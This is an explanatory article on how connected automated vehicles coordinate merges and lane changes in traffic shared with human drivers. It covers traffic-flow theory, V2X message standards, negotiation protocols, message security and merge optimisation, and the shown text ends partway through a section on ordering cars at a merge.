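# Cooperative driving among self-driving vehicles in traffic shared with human drivers

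## What is cooperative driving, and why do merges and lane changes slow traffic?

In cooperative driving, vehicles exchange radio messages with each other or with roadside equipment to coordinate movements that each would otherwise plan alone. The standard example is a motorway merge. Suppose a car on a ramp is approaching a full lane, where traffic moves at 100 km/h with about 50 metres from one front bumper to the next. Two consecutive cars in that lane are automated and carry radios. If the ramp car sends a message early enough, the rear car can slow slightly to widen the gap, and the ramp car can enter at full speed. Without the message, the driver on the ramp may have to slow down or stop while looking for a gap, and then pull out in front of much faster traffic. *Comparing Merging Behaviors of Drivers with Vehicles Equipped with Level 3 Automation* (2025), a driving-simulator report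 from the US Federal Highway Administration, describes how the slow entry can send a braking wave back along the motorway and how a small, early slowdown can prevent it.

The two cars with radios are connected automated vehicles (CAVs). A CAV controls some or all of its own driving and exchanges data with other vehicles, roadside equipment or a server. Messages between vehicles are called V2V, and those between vehicles and roadside equipment are called V2I. Most of the cars around the pair are human-driven vehicles, which normally send and receive no data. Traffic in which both kinds share the same lanes is called mixed traffic, and the share of CAVs among all vehicles is the penetration rate.

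Only the rear car of the pair has to act to open the gap, which matters when few cars are CAVs. If CAVs make up 10% of traffic and are scattered at random, one car in ten can open a gap, but a manoeuvre that needs two CAVs in a row is possible for only one neighbouring pair in a hundred.

### Who drives, and who cooperates

Automation and cooperation are separate properties. SAE International, the engineering society whose vocabulary most of this field uses, grades automation from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5. At Level 1 the car controls either its speed or its steering. At Level 2 it controls both while the driver supervises. From Level 3 upwards the system does all of the driving, though only under set conditions until Level 5. No level requires the car to communicate by radio, and *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023) calls automated vehicles "individual"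 if they rely only on their own cameras, lidar and radar. A car with no automation can also have a transmitter.

SAE International's standard J3216, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (current edition 2025), covers machine-to-machine messages that help a vehicle perform the driving task while its automation is switched on. It includes a disclaimer that nothing in it should suggest that automation needs cooperation to be safe. The argument for cooperative driving therefore has to rest on what it adds, mainly smoother traffic flow and some extra margin of safety.

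J3216 divides cooperation into four classes. SAE's summary table matches each class with things people already do in traffic without radios. FHWA's *Cooperative Driving Automation Transportation Systems Management and Operations Strategies and Use Cases* reproduces the table.

In Class A, status-sharing, a vehicle reports its position, its speed and what it can detect. The everyday counterpart is the brake light. At a merge, reports from a car on the motorway would let an automated car on the ramp choose its speed while an embankment still blocks its sensors. FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, states that human-driven vehicles can take part in this class. They can do so because the device that sends the data does not need to control the car.

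In Class B, intent-sharing, vehicles also communicate what they plan to do, as human drivers do with a turn signal. In *Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving*, Mahajan and Zhang (2023) simulated a merge in which a CAV in the right-hand lane committed to holding its speed, moving left, speeding up or slowing down. A second CAV, on the ramp, learned by trial and error how to merge among four simulated human-driven vehicles, in one version with a message giving the first CAV's intent and in another without it. The message made its merges more reliable and more efficient. But in Class B the sender carries out its plan whatever the receiver does, and Mahajan and Zhang left for later work which intent the motorway car should choose, and therefore whether it should give way at all.

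That question belongs to Class C, agreement-seeking. FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) distinguishes "What I plan to do" from "What I want you to do" and describes vehicles exchanging proposals and accepting or rejecting them. In FHWA's *Integrated Highway Prototype Using Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA)* (2025), a closed-track project, a vehicle on the merge lane asked to join a platoon (a string of vehicles linked by radio), and the lead vehicle accepted. The boundary with Class B is not sharp because agreement can be implicit, as *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (2023) points out. For example, one car announces that it needs to change lanes, another changes its published trajectory to move out of the way, and the first infers consent.

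In Class D, or prescriptive cooperation, vehicles follow instructions from an authorised body, much as drivers follow a police officer directing cars into a lane. SAE International's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes a merge in which roadside infrastructure gives the instructions. In the *CoSafe* (2026) design, a roadside unit collects the planned trajectories of the automated vehicles within its range and sends replacements only to those whose plans it flags as unsafe.

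Part of this scheme cannot apply to human-driven cars. According to FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025), a device that has no control over its vehicle cannot take part in Class D, which excludes any car with a person at the wheel. The Class C definition also does not cover these cars' planning. CAVs can therefore negotiate with one another about a human driver, but they can hardly negotiate with the driver, who sees only a gap opening or closing.

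### Flow, density and capacity

Three quantities describe traffic in a lane. Flow is the number of vehicles that pass a point in an hour, density is the number on a kilometre of lane, and speed is their average speed. When conditions are steady along the road,

flow = density × speed.

A lane with 20 vehicles per kilometre travelling at 100 km/h carries 2,000 vehicles an hour. Flow can also be calculated from the headway, the time between the fronts of two successive vehicles passing the same point. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the hourly flow in a lane is 3,600 divided by the mean headway in seconds, and a mean headway of 1.8 seconds gives 2,000 vehicles an hour. A lane's capacity, the largest flow it can sustain, therefore depends on the shortest average headway that drivers will maintain. *Capacity drop accounting for microscopic vehicle interaction effects* (Han, Liu and colleagues,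 2026) reports a five-minute peak of 2,080 vehicles an hour per lane on an urban expressway in Nanjing, or one vehicle every 1.73 seconds.

On an empty road, adding cars increases flow. Past a certain density, drivers slow down, and eventually the loss of speed outweighs the extra cars and flow falls. Engineers call the curve of flow against density the fundamental diagram. *Revisiting the empirical fundamental relationship of traffic flow for highways* (Anupriya, Graham and colleagues, 2021) notes that measurements on the congested side of the curve scatter so widely that some researchers have doubted whether any reproducible relationship exists there.

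### What a merge does to a full lane

A gap is the clear space between the rear of one vehicle and the front of the next. Five-metre cars travelling at 100 km/h with a headway of 1.8 seconds have 45-metre gaps between them. Gap acceptance is the decision whether a gap is large enough to enter, and a driver's critical gap is the smallest one that driver will accept. If another five-metre car enters the middle of a 45-metre gap, it has 20 metres, or about 0.7 seconds, both in front and behind. Some drivers accept that, while others wait for a larger gap until they reach the end of the ramp.

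To get back to a headway of 1.8 seconds, the car behind the newcomer must drop back 50 metres. With 18 seconds' notice, it can do so by driving 10 km/h slower than the rest. With five seconds, it must average 36 km/h slower, which requires substantial braking. Each car behind must then drop back the same 50 metres, until the disturbance reaches a spare gap that can absorb it. The main mechanical reason to send a message early is that the followers can slow down gently to make room, although the merge still needs the same space. The message must be sent well in advance, since a car at 90 km/h covers 450 metres in 18 seconds.

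A forced lane change works the same way, with an exit or a closed lane in place of the end of the ramp. Improper lane changes and merges also cause crashes. FHWA's simulator report cites an estimate of 240,000 to 610,000 such police-reported crashes a year.

Early notice cannot increase the lane's capacity, though, because every extra car still takes up 1.8 seconds of lane time, however its entry was arranged. If the motorway and the ramp together bring more vehicles than the lane downstream can carry, a queue forms. *A kinematic wave theory of capacity drop* (2013) describes how the flow out of the queue then falls below what the same road carried before.

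### The capacity drop

Estimates of this loss, called the capacity drop, vary widely. Hall and Agyemang-Duah put it at roughly 6% in their 1991 paper, *Freeway Capacity Drop and the Definition of Capacity*. Han and colleagues' review gives 3% to 18% across sites, and 5% to 18% at a single merge observed at different times. A drop of 3% to 18% would cut a lane's flow from 2,000 vehicles an hour to between 1,640 and 1,940. The average headway would rise from 1.8 seconds to between 1.86 and 2.2 seconds, so at most a few tenths of a second per driver account for the whole drop.

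A car that joins a lane well below the speed of its traffic cannot accelerate quickly enough to stay with the vehicle ahead, so a gap opens in front of it. Hesitation also opens gaps. Han and colleagues filmed two weaving sections in Nanjing with drones and found drivers who began to accelerate late after braking. Lane changes and sharp braking often trigger this delay. In one example, two drivers were 3.5 and 4.2 seconds later than a normal reaction time would explain. A car that stays at 20 km/h for an extra 3.5 seconds while the traffic ahead has returned to 80 km/h ends up 58 metres further back, which is more road than one car needs at that speed.

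However, when the entering car matches the speed of the lane, the flow can briefly rise, because drivers tolerate a short headway for a while before widening the gap. *A microscopic investigation into the capacity drop* also reports that traffic leaves a jam at a higher rate when the jam is moving faster. Both findings suggest that a cooperative merge should aim to bring the car in at lane speed and cause as little hard braking as possible behind it.

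Not everyone accepts that the capacity drop is real. Anupriya and colleagues list measurements from 2% to 25%, along with a study of a San Diego merge that found almost no drop. They also discuss the economists Anderson and Davis, who found no evidence that flow falls as demand rises. Anupriya and colleagues reply that ordinary curve-fitting ignores driver behaviour, weather and other influences, which may severely bias estimates of both capacity and its drop. The drop has been measured at enough sites that its existence seems fairly secure, but its size at any given merge is much less certain. This uncertainty also affects estimates of the benefits of cooperative driving, because a simulation that assumes a large drop will show a large benefit from anything that prevents it.

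### Following the car ahead

So far the drivers have had no rule for following one another. In 2000 Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, supplied one that researchers still use widely, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). It gives a vehicle's acceleration at every moment:

dv/dt = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

s\* = s₀ + vT + v·Δv / (2√(ab))

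The symbols have plain meanings:

- v is the vehicle's speed, and v₀ the speed its driver would choose on an empty road.
- s is the actual gap to the car ahead, and s\* the gap the driver wants at that moment.
- Δv is the closing speed, positive when the car is catching up with its leader.
- s₀ is the gap kept at a standstill, and T the time gap kept when moving.
- a is the maximum acceleration, and b a comfortable rate of braking.
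- δ sets how acceleration fades as the car nears v₀; Treiber and colleagues use 4.

The first two terms in the bracket accelerate the car towards its preferred speed. The last term holds it back when the gap is smaller than the driver wants. With illustrative values of v₀ = 120 km/h, T = 1.5 seconds, s₀ = 2 metres, a = 1 m/s² and b = 1.5 m/s², the car settles 34 metres behind its leader at a steady 72 km/h. If the leader suddenly slows by 2 m/s, the desired gap rises from 32 metres to 48 and the follower brakes at about 1.1 m/s².

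The next driver reacts to that braking, then the one behind does too. The disturbance dies out if each car loses a little less speed than the one in front, a property called string stability. If each loses a little more, a tap on the brakes can bring traffic to a standstill some distance back. The result is a stop-and-go wave, a band of slow traffic that moves backwards along the road. Treiber and colleagues give its typical speed as about 15 km/h. *NOVA* (2026) measures string stability by dividing the speed disturbance at the rear of a line of vehicles by that at the front. Its version of the IDM scored 1.724, so a 5 km/h dip in speed at the front would become an 8.6 km/h dip at the rear.

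For small disturbances the model yields an exact condition. Let K be the acceleration a driver adds for each extra metre of gap, L the acceleration added for each metre per second by which the leader pulls away, and M the acceleration given up for each metre per second of the driver's own speed. Disturbances never grow from one car to the next if

M² + 2LM ≥ 2K.

Responding to the speed difference makes the line more stable, but responding strongly to the gap alone makes it less stable, because the gap changes only after the speeds do. With the numbers above, the line is barely stable at 72 km/h (0.107 against 0.102) and unstable at 36 km/h (0.202 against 0.232). At the lower speed, the worst ripple grows by only 0.7% per car, too little for any driver to notice, but it doubles over a hundred cars. If drivers accelerate faster, with a = 2 m/s², the line becomes stable at 36 km/h.

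Automated cars follow rules of the same general kind, and engineers can tune them. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) is the common version. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as using the car's own sensors to hold a set speed when the road ahead is clear and a set gap when it is not. ACC does not necessarily calm traffic. *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019) fitted models to production cars and simulated lines of them behind a leader that slowed by 6 mph. Among the systems that failed the stability test, the drop in speed grew from car to car. For almost all of them, it grew faster at the shortest following setting, which would otherwise increase road capacity the most.

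Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) is an attempt to solve that problem. *Cooperative Automated Driving Systems* (2020) defines it as ACC combined with V2V messages from the vehicle or vehicles directly ahead. A CACC car can learn of a speed change several vehicles ahead before its own gap begins to shrink, so it can follow more closely without making the line unstable. But it needs a suitable partner in front, and at a penetration rate of 10% it usually won't have one.

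### From automated highways to shared roads

Early programmes could take it for granted that automated vehicles would have others to cooperate with. In the 1990s FHWA set up the National Automated Highway System Consortium, whose members included General Motors and the University of California, Berkeley, to show how automated vehicles and highways could benefit society. Its 1997 demonstration, on Interstate 15 in San Diego, included high-speed platoons coordinated by V2V messages and CACC. Lee and colleagues list the obstacles that remained: infrastructure that was hard to scale, unreliable communication and imprecise positioning. The programme ended in the late 1990s as research budgets at the US Department of Transportation tightened. Later work, from the desert races held by the military research agency DARPA in 2004 and 2005 to the robotaxi companies, concentrated on making a single vehicle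 drive itself. Interest in traffic as a whole returned in the 2010s, but researchers now assumed that automated cars would share the road with human drivers. In November 2022, Lee and colleagues put 100 automated cars into ordinary traffic near Nashville.

In *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that cooperative methods work well when every vehicle is a connected self-driving vehicle (CAV) but much less well when some drivers are human. This is partly because most of these methods model human drivers as passive, always cooperative or always competitive. They cite field experiments in which efficiency fell by up to 14% in mixed traffic.

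## What do the vehicles tell one another, and can the messages be relied on?

To join a full lane without braking, a CAV needs information on where the other cars are, what they are about to do, and whether one of them will make room. A different type of message carries each kind of information. SAE International defines the US versions, and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) defines the European ones.

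| Information | European message | US message | Usual interval | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sender's own position and motion | Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM) | Basic Safety Message (BSM) | 0.1 to 1 s | Production cars |
| Objects the sender has detected | Collective Perception Message (CPM) | Sensor-Sharing Message | 0.1 to 1 s | Standards and trials |
| Plans and requests | Manoeuvre Coordination Message (MCM) | Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Message (MSCM) | 0.1 to 1 s in tests | Early standards and research |

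### Status messages

A status message gives the sender's position, speed, heading and size, and details such as whether it is braking. SAE's message dictionary, J2735, defines the BSM, which cars normally send ten times a second. A car sends CAMs more often when it is turning or braking than when it is standing in a queue. Another European message, the DENM, warns of events such as a stationary vehicle or a closed lane.

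Status messages describe only the present, so the receiver has to allow for the fact that a car reporting 100 km/h may be about to brake. They also describe only the sender, which is a bigger drawback in mixed traffic. Where few cars are CAVs, a map built from these messages alone would leave out most of the traffic.

### Reporting cars that have no radio

Collective perception supplies much of that map. A CAV detects the vehicles around it with cameras, radar and lidar and broadcasts a list of them, so the data can include human-driven vehicles that send nothing themselves. ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (2023) defines the European message, the CPM, and SAE J3224 covers the US equivalent.

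A CPM describes the sender, its sensors and the objects they have detected. It must include each object's position. It can also include the object's speed, acceleration, dimensions and class, such as car or pedestrian, with a probability for the class. Each value for position or motion comes with an error margin at 95% confidence.

Listing every object in every message would waste radio capacity, so ETSI sets thresholds for when to include one. The sender includes a newly detected vehicle in its next message. It includes the vehicle again once the vehicle has moved more than 4 metres, changed speed by more than 0.5 m/s or turned by at least 4 degrees since the last report, or after one second even if none of these has happened. A sender that can transmit every 0.1 seconds therefore reports a car travelling at 100 km/h every 0.2 seconds and a stationary one every second.

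Several CAVs may detect the same car and all report it. When the channel is congested, a sender can leave out the objects that matter least to others, and ETSI lists several ways of ranking them. One method gives a low rank to objects that other CAVs have just reported. Another gives a low rank to vehicles that broadcast their own position, which keeps human-driven vehicles without radios near the top.

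### Merging the lists

Suppose a CAV on a ramp receives a list of objects from a CAV on the motorway. The CAV on the ramp first converts the positions into its own coordinates. Then it uses the measurement time that the CPM gives for each object to project all the positions forward to the same instant, because a car at 100 km/h covers 2.8 metres in a tenth of a second. Next it identifies which of the objects are cars it has already detected. It has to match them by position, speed and size, because each sender assigns its own identification numbers at random. Finally it combines the matching entries and adds the rest as cars that only the sender could detect.

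Matching goes wrong when clocks or positions disagree. With a clock error of 0.2 seconds, a car at 100 km/h appears 5.6 metres from its true position, which is more than its own length. The receiver may then record two cars where there is one and pass up a free gap. Treating two cars as one is more dangerous, because the receiver then finds a gap that does not exist.

Most earlier methods assume that all clocks agree. *Managed Automated Driving (MAD)* (Mizdrak, Lucente and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that estimates the clock difference from the traffic. It turns the locally detected objects into a probability map, then searches for the shift in position and time that best fits the received objects to the map. The method needs some objects that both sides have detected, and there may be none at a ramp where an embankment hides the whole motorway.

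Sensors also report things that are not there. ETSI scores each object from 0 to 15 by averaging ratings for how long the sender has tracked it, how confident the detector is, and how consistently the detector finds it. By default, only objects that score above 3 go into a CPM. This is a weak filter against new errors. A false object that a detector finds once, with 60% confidence, gets 0 for age, 9 for confidence and 15 for consistency, an average of 8. If the sender updates the score every 0.1 seconds and the detector then misses the object twice in a row, the score drops to 2 and the sender leaves the object out of later messages, but receivers have already been told about it. The sender can include the score with the object, so a cautious receiver can set a higher threshold.

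### Intent messages on two Michigan highways

Even with a complete map, the receiving vehicle must still predict what will happen in the next few seconds. Intent messages narrow the possibilities. In *Evaluating Intent Sharing Communication using Real Connected Vehicles*, a University of Michigan and Toyota project, Wang, Avedisov and colleagues (2023) tried two ways of writing these messages.

The compact version of the message gives limits on how the car will move. A car might announce that for the next five seconds it will stay in its lane and drive at between 22 and 25 m/s. It will then have covered between 110 and 125 metres, which leaves the receiver with 15 metres of uncertainty. Without the message, the receiver would have to allow for hard braking, and a car that brakes at 6 m/s² from 23.5 m/s stops after 46 metres. The longer version lists the stretches of road that the car will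 occupy at a series of future moments. Receivers can use the list with less calculation, but it takes up 431 bytes in one example and up to 1,231 with finer time steps, compared with 51 bytes for the limits.

Wang and colleagues sent both versions on US-23, a rural highway, and on an urban part of I-275. A person drove the sending car past a receiver parked near the road, and commercially available radios transmitted ten intent messages a second. The share of messages that arrived fell with distance, and fell faster for the larger messages. Delivery was also worse on I-275, where more buildings and vehicles were in the way.

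These road tests measured only message delivery, and no car merged. The evidence that intent messages help comes from a simulation in which a car waits at a standstill to join a road while another approaches at about 30 mph. Each time a status message arrives, the waiting car calculates whether it can safely go first. The period in which it could safely do so was longer with intent messages than with status messages alone. This gain hardly changed as the share of messages delivered fell from 100% to 40%, but it dropped sharply below 40%.

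The tolerance for lost messages makes sense, because each message covers the next ten seconds and another follows a tenth of a second later. At 40% delivery, the chance of receiving nothing for a full second is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. At 10% delivery, it is 35%. This calculation, like the simulation, treats each loss as independent. On a real road, a lorry between two cars can block every message for several seconds, so 40% delivery may be less reliable than these figures suggest.

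Wang and colleagues point out that a human-driven vehicle with a radio could also send intent messages, with limits taken from the driver's past behaviour. Such a message would only forecast what the driver will do, because the driver hasn't committed to anything.

### The manoeuvre standards

A CAV needs a negotiation protocol to ask another car to change its plan. SAE's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (J3186, 2023) is the first edition of the US standard. Europe is at an earlier stage. ETSI's *Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024) compares message formats from French, German and EU research projects and proposes a common draft.

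In the draft, every vehicle regularly broadcasts the path it plans to follow. If a car would prefer a different path but a vehicle with priority is in the way, it broadcasts the preferred path too. The vehicle with priority can agree by changing the path it broadcasts, or it can send an explicit acceptance or refusal. A car can also offer to take an alternative path that would help another vehicle. If the plans still conflict, traffic law applies and both cars fall back on a safe action, typically slowing down.

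Each path has a cost between −1 and 1, which indicates how much the sender would gain or lose by driving it. There is no common formula for this cost, so 0.3 from one manufacturer's car does not mean the same as 0.3 from another's. ETSI treats the numbers as showing a trend at best. It also seems that a manufacturer could use them to overstate its cars' needs.

In J3186, a car can instead ask for a piece of road. According to ETSI's comparison, it can define the space by position, by trajectory, or by the one or two vehicles around it. Defining the space by nearby vehicles suits a merge well, because the gap a car wants moves with the traffic.

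### A lane change, message by message

*Towards effective V2X maneuver coordinations* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2024) works out a full exchange in line with J3186. Suppose car A wants to move left to pass a lorry, and car B is in the left lane, slightly behind car A.

1. Both cars broadcast their intent at least once a second, and more often when their plans change.
2. A sends B a request every 0.1 seconds. The request identifies both cars and the manoeuvre, and it gives the time at which A started asking and the time at which A expects to finish. B can then work to the same deadlines.
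3. If B agrees, it sends an acceptance every 0.1 seconds until A confirms. If B declines, it promptly sends an ordinary intent message, which shows A that B has not accepted.
4. A sends a confirmation every 0.1 seconds until the manoeuvre is over. When the first one arrives, B starts to slow down and open the gap.
5. A changes lane and goes back to ordinary intent messages. The first of these to reach B ends the agreement.

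Since the cars repeat every message, losing one delays the exchange by only a tenth of a second. They have one second to agree. If no request gets through in that time, A gives up and B carries on as before. If no acceptance gets through, both abandon the attempt.

Losing all of the confirmations is more awkward, because B drops out when the second is up, while A, which already has B's acceptance, keeps waiting for a gap that B will not open. A finds out only when an intent message from B arrives or time runs out. This should waste time but not cause a crash, provided A follows the rule in ETSI's lane-change example and moves only after its own sensors have confirmed the gap. If A has not changed lane within three seconds of the expected finish, both cars stop trying, at most eight seconds after the first request.

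If the traffic shifts and A can change lanes without help, it goes back to sending intent messages. B is free as soon as one arrives, so this design needs no special cancellation message. B may wait up to a second for that message, or longer if the first one is lost, and cannot help anyone else in the meantime.

Molina-Masegosa and colleagues simulated these exchanges on a motorway with three lanes in each direction, where 80% of the vehicles were cars and the rest lorries. The table gives the percentage of attempts that ended in each way.

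| Outcome | 10 vehicles per km per lane | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A changed lane as planned | 62.3 | 54.8 | 43.1 | 27.0 |
| B was busy with another exchange | 9.2 | 8.3 | 14.1 | 24.9 |
| Messages did not get through | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| A could not change lane in time | 26.4 | 33.3 | 38.3 | 43.1 |
| A made a different lane change | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 4.9 |

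Most failures came after the cars had agreed on a plan, because the traffic around them no longer matched it. The radio almost never caused a failure. At 20 vehicles per kilometre, the density of a full lane at 100 km/h, fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

The percentages make the protocol look somewhat worse than it is. A car whose partner was busy usually tried again immediately, and every retry counted as another failure. The number of successful lane changes per vehicle rose with density, because more cars needed help. Still, better radios seem unlikely to improve these results much. Better prediction of the surrounding traffic and a rule against repeated requests to busy cars would probably do more.

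### When to ask

It would also help if cars sent fewer pointless requests, and a car can rule some of them out in advance. Wang, Avedisov and colleagues (2024), in *Negotiation in Cooperative Maneuvering using Conflict Analysis*, derived a test for this from the cars' possible arrival times. Suppose a car on the main road sends an intent message saying it will reach a junction in 6 to 9 seconds, and another car is waiting to turn right into the main road ahead of it.

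If the turning car can clear the junction within 6 seconds, it can go without asking. If it needs more than 9 seconds even at its quickest, it has to wait, and a request would be useless. Between those limits, whether it can go depends on what the approaching car does. A cautious car with only an intent message would wait, so a request is worth sending in this case. The approaching car can accept and, if necessary, require the turning car to be clear within 9 seconds.

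Wang and colleagues tested negotiation between two real cars, both with human drivers, at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. The messages were only about 100 bytes long. Negotiation saved time compared with status and intent messages alone, but it saved less as communication delay grew.

### Delay, range and position error

ETSI measures that delay from when one vehicle's sensor data become available to when another vehicle has reached a decision. Direct radio accounts for a few milliseconds, and sensor processing, planning and security checks account for the rest.

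Mizdrak and colleagues measured most of this chain at a junction in Braunschweig, where roadside computers planned paths for automated cars. The median delay between a car's status message and the arrival of its new path was 49 milliseconds, and the longest was 69. A car at 100 km/h travels 1.4 metres in 49 milliseconds, which is tolerable for most manoeuvres. Every path message sent from the roadside arrived. Although the test used only two cars in favourable conditions, the delay seemed to rise within a run, probably because more CPMs were occupying the channel. In a separate article, Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues warn that frequent manoeuvre messages could saturate the channel. The Braunschweig results don't establish how long the delay would be on a motorway with hundreds of radios in range.

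Communication range limits merging less than the distance to the merge suggests, because the cars only need to reach each other. With 18 seconds' notice, a motorway car averaging 100 km/h starts 500 metres from the merge and a ramp car averaging 60 km/h starts 300 metres from it, so they are only about 200 metres apart. An embankment or a line of lorries between the two roads is likely to cause more trouble than the distance.

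Position error is a more serious concern. If a car is driving down the centre of a lane 3.5 metres wide, a sideways error of 2 metres places its reported position in the neighbouring lane. A request might then go to the wrong vehicle, or a car might slow down for a merge that will happen in front of another vehicle. ETSI's draft reduces this risk by describing paths by lane, such as "second right of 3", as well as by coordinates. This works only if both cars' maps or cameras show the same number of lanes.

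### Forged messages and honest mistakes

Anyone with a suitable radio could report a car that does not exist, or claim to be an ambulance. To prevent this, European senders sign their messages cryptographically. Under ETSI's perception standard, each sender holds a private key and a certificate that lists the kinds of message it may send. The receiver checks the signature against the certificate and discards any message that goes beyond those permissions. An outsider without a valid key cannot produce a message that passes the check, or alter someone else's message without being detected.

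However, a signature proves only that an authorised device sent the message. A car with a faulty sensor, or one whose computer an attacker has taken over, can sign a false report as easily as a true one. ETSI therefore wants receivers to check whether messages are plausible, compare them with their own sensor data and report senders that misbehave. But collective perception is most valuable for objects that the receiver cannot detect, and the receiver cannot check reports of those objects against its own sensors. It helps if two other CAVs report the same object independently, but at a low penetration rate there will often be only one.

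Under privacy rules, cars change their identifiers from time to time so that nobody can track them. After a change, the sender also gives every object in its CPMs a new number. If car B changed its identifier halfway through the lane change described above, car A would no longer recognise it as its partner. ETSI suggests that cars could keep the same identifier until a manoeuvre is over.

None of these measures makes a message certain enough to act on blindly, and the more robust designs do not require such certainty. A car can slow down a little in response to a message, which does little harm if the message is wrong, and wait to change lanes until its sensors confirm the gap. The cars in Braunschweig checked each path they received and kept a backup path of their own in case the messages stopped.

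### Direct radio or a server

Messages can travel directly between vehicles or through the mobile network to a server. Direct radio uses one of two rival technologies, ITS-G5 or cellular V2X (C-V2X). *List of standards* (2024) describes ITS-G5, the European one, as a form of the Wi-Fi standard IEEE 802.11p that operates in the 5.9 GHz band. C-V2X comes from mobile-phone technology but has a direct mode that needs no base station. A radio of one type cannot decode signals from the other, so two CAVs side by side may be unable to communicate.

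A server avoids that problem and covers a much wider area. But it has no sensors on the road, so it must collect data from vehicles and roadside equipment before it can send instructions back. ETSI notes that the delays in both directions add up, and that fast-changing data may be out of date on arrival. A server inside a mobile base station could nearly match the few-millisecond delay of direct radio, but operators would need one everywhere CAVs drive. A server in a distant data centre also adds internet delay.

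How much a delay matters depends on the task. A server like the one in the Nashville trial, which suggested speeds for traffic further along the road, can use data a few seconds old. A car opening a gap needs newer data, because at 100 km/h it travels 28 metres in one second, more than half the distance between successive cars in a full lane.

### Spectrum and deployment

Regulators in the three largest markets have set aside radio spectrum around 5.9 GHz, but on different terms. In 2020 the US Federal Communications Commission reduced the band for vehicle radios to 30 MHz, from 5.895 to 5.925 GHz. In 2024 it adopted rules for C-V2X in that band and began a two-year phase-out of the older Wi-Fi-based radios. The European Commission's 2020 decision covers 5.875 to 5.935 GHz, part of it for urban rail, and does not prescribe a technology. China's industry ministry assigned 5.905 to 5.925 GHz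 to direct C-V2X in 2018. A manufacturer that sells the same model in all three markets may therefore have to fit different radios.

Some ordinary cars already have ITS-G5. Volkswagen began fitting it with the eighth-generation Golf, launched in 2019, mainly so that cars could warn one another of hazards. Mizdrak and colleagues found in 2026 that most real-world systems still only share information and intent, and that cooperative planning rarely gets beyond simulation. ETSI's *Collective Perception Service (CPS); Interoperability tests specification* (2024) sets out how to check that collective perception equipment from different manufacturers works together, but manoeuvre coordination still lacks a finished European standard. On most roads today, then, a CAV that sends a lane-change request is unlikely to have a vehicle nearby that can answer it.

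Standards also do not require competing companies to cooperate. A robotaxi operator that shared its cars' detections and plans would help its rivals' vehicles as well as its own, and would gain little in return until those rivals did the same. The road and track tests described here used research vehicles or cars with human drivers, so they do not show whether rival robotaxi fleets would share this information with each other.

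## How do vehicles coordinate a merge when some drivers cannot be told what to do?

Merging two streams of cars into one lane involves two decisions. Sequencing sets the order in which the cars pass the merge point, and trajectory planning sets each CAV's speed on the way there so that it arrives in its slot. Each decision depends on the other, because the cars must be able to reach their slots, and a car cannot plan its speed without knowing its slot. If every car is a CAV, a computer can make both decisions and the cars will follow them. *Stochastic Time-Optimal Trajectory Planning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2023) cites a forecast that CAVs will not fully replace human-driven cars before 2060. Until then, the sequence will include human drivers who do not know they have been assigned a slot.

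### Planning one car's speed

The basic method comes from work on traffic made up only of CAVs. Xiao and Cassandras (2018), in *Decentralized Optimal Merging Control for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, considered two single-lane roads that meet at a merge point, with a control zone of the same length on each. A car enters the zone at time t₀ and reaches the merge point at time tₘ. It chooses its acceleration u at every moment to minimise

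J = β(tₘ − t₀) + ∫ ½u² dt,

where the integral runs from t₀ to tₘ. The car must also respect these limits:

- z ≥ φv + δ at all times, where z is the distance to the car ahead on the same road and v is the car's own speed.
- The same inequality at the merge point, for a car from the other road that has just passed it.
- Minimum and maximum values for speed and for acceleration.

The first term of J penalises travel time. The second penalises speeding up and slowing down, as a proxy for energy use. Because the acceleration is squared, doubling it quadruples the penalty, so minimising J favours small, early changes of speed over late, hard ones. The weight β sets how much travel time counts relative to acceleration. With β = 0.5, one second of travel time adds as much to J as one second of accelerating at 1 m/s². In the limits, φ is a reaction time, usually 1.8 seconds, and δ allows for the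 length of the cars.

If the car reaches none of the limits, its best acceleration falls linearly to zero at the merge point. Suppose a ramp car enters a 400-metre control zone at 72 km/h, with β = 1.6. It first accelerates at 0.94 m/s² and reaches the merge point after 16 seconds at 99 km/h. At a constant speed it would have taken 20 seconds.

When a coordinator has already given the car a slot, the time term drops out and the car minimises only the squared acceleration. With a slot at 18 seconds, the same car would arrive at only 84 km/h. A later slot therefore saves energy but makes the car enter more slowly, when it should match the speed of the lane. A planner can avoid this by also fixing the arrival speed, as Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) do in *Cooperative control method for freeway ramp merging in mixed traffic environments*.

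Each car can do this calculation itself with data from at most two others, the one ahead in its lane and the one before it in the order. Xiao and Cassandras also found exact solutions for cases where the safety distance restricts the car's motion. With several lanes, exact solutions take too much computation, so *Decentralized Optimal Control in Multi-lane Merging for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xiao, Cassandras and Belta, 2020) adds barrier functions. A barrier function turns a safety limit into a cap on how fast the spare distance may shrink. For example, if a car may use up at most half of its spare distance per second, it can close in at 10 m/s with 20 metres to spare, but at only 1 m/s with 2 metres. The resulting limit on acceleration is simple enough to recalculate many times a second.

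### Choosing the order

The simplest rule is first come, first served, which needs almost no computing. Xiao and Cassandras order the cars by the time they enter the control zone, and justify this order as simple and often fair. But the rule doesn't account for what kind of car is in each position, and a human driver usually needs more space than a CAV following another CAV.

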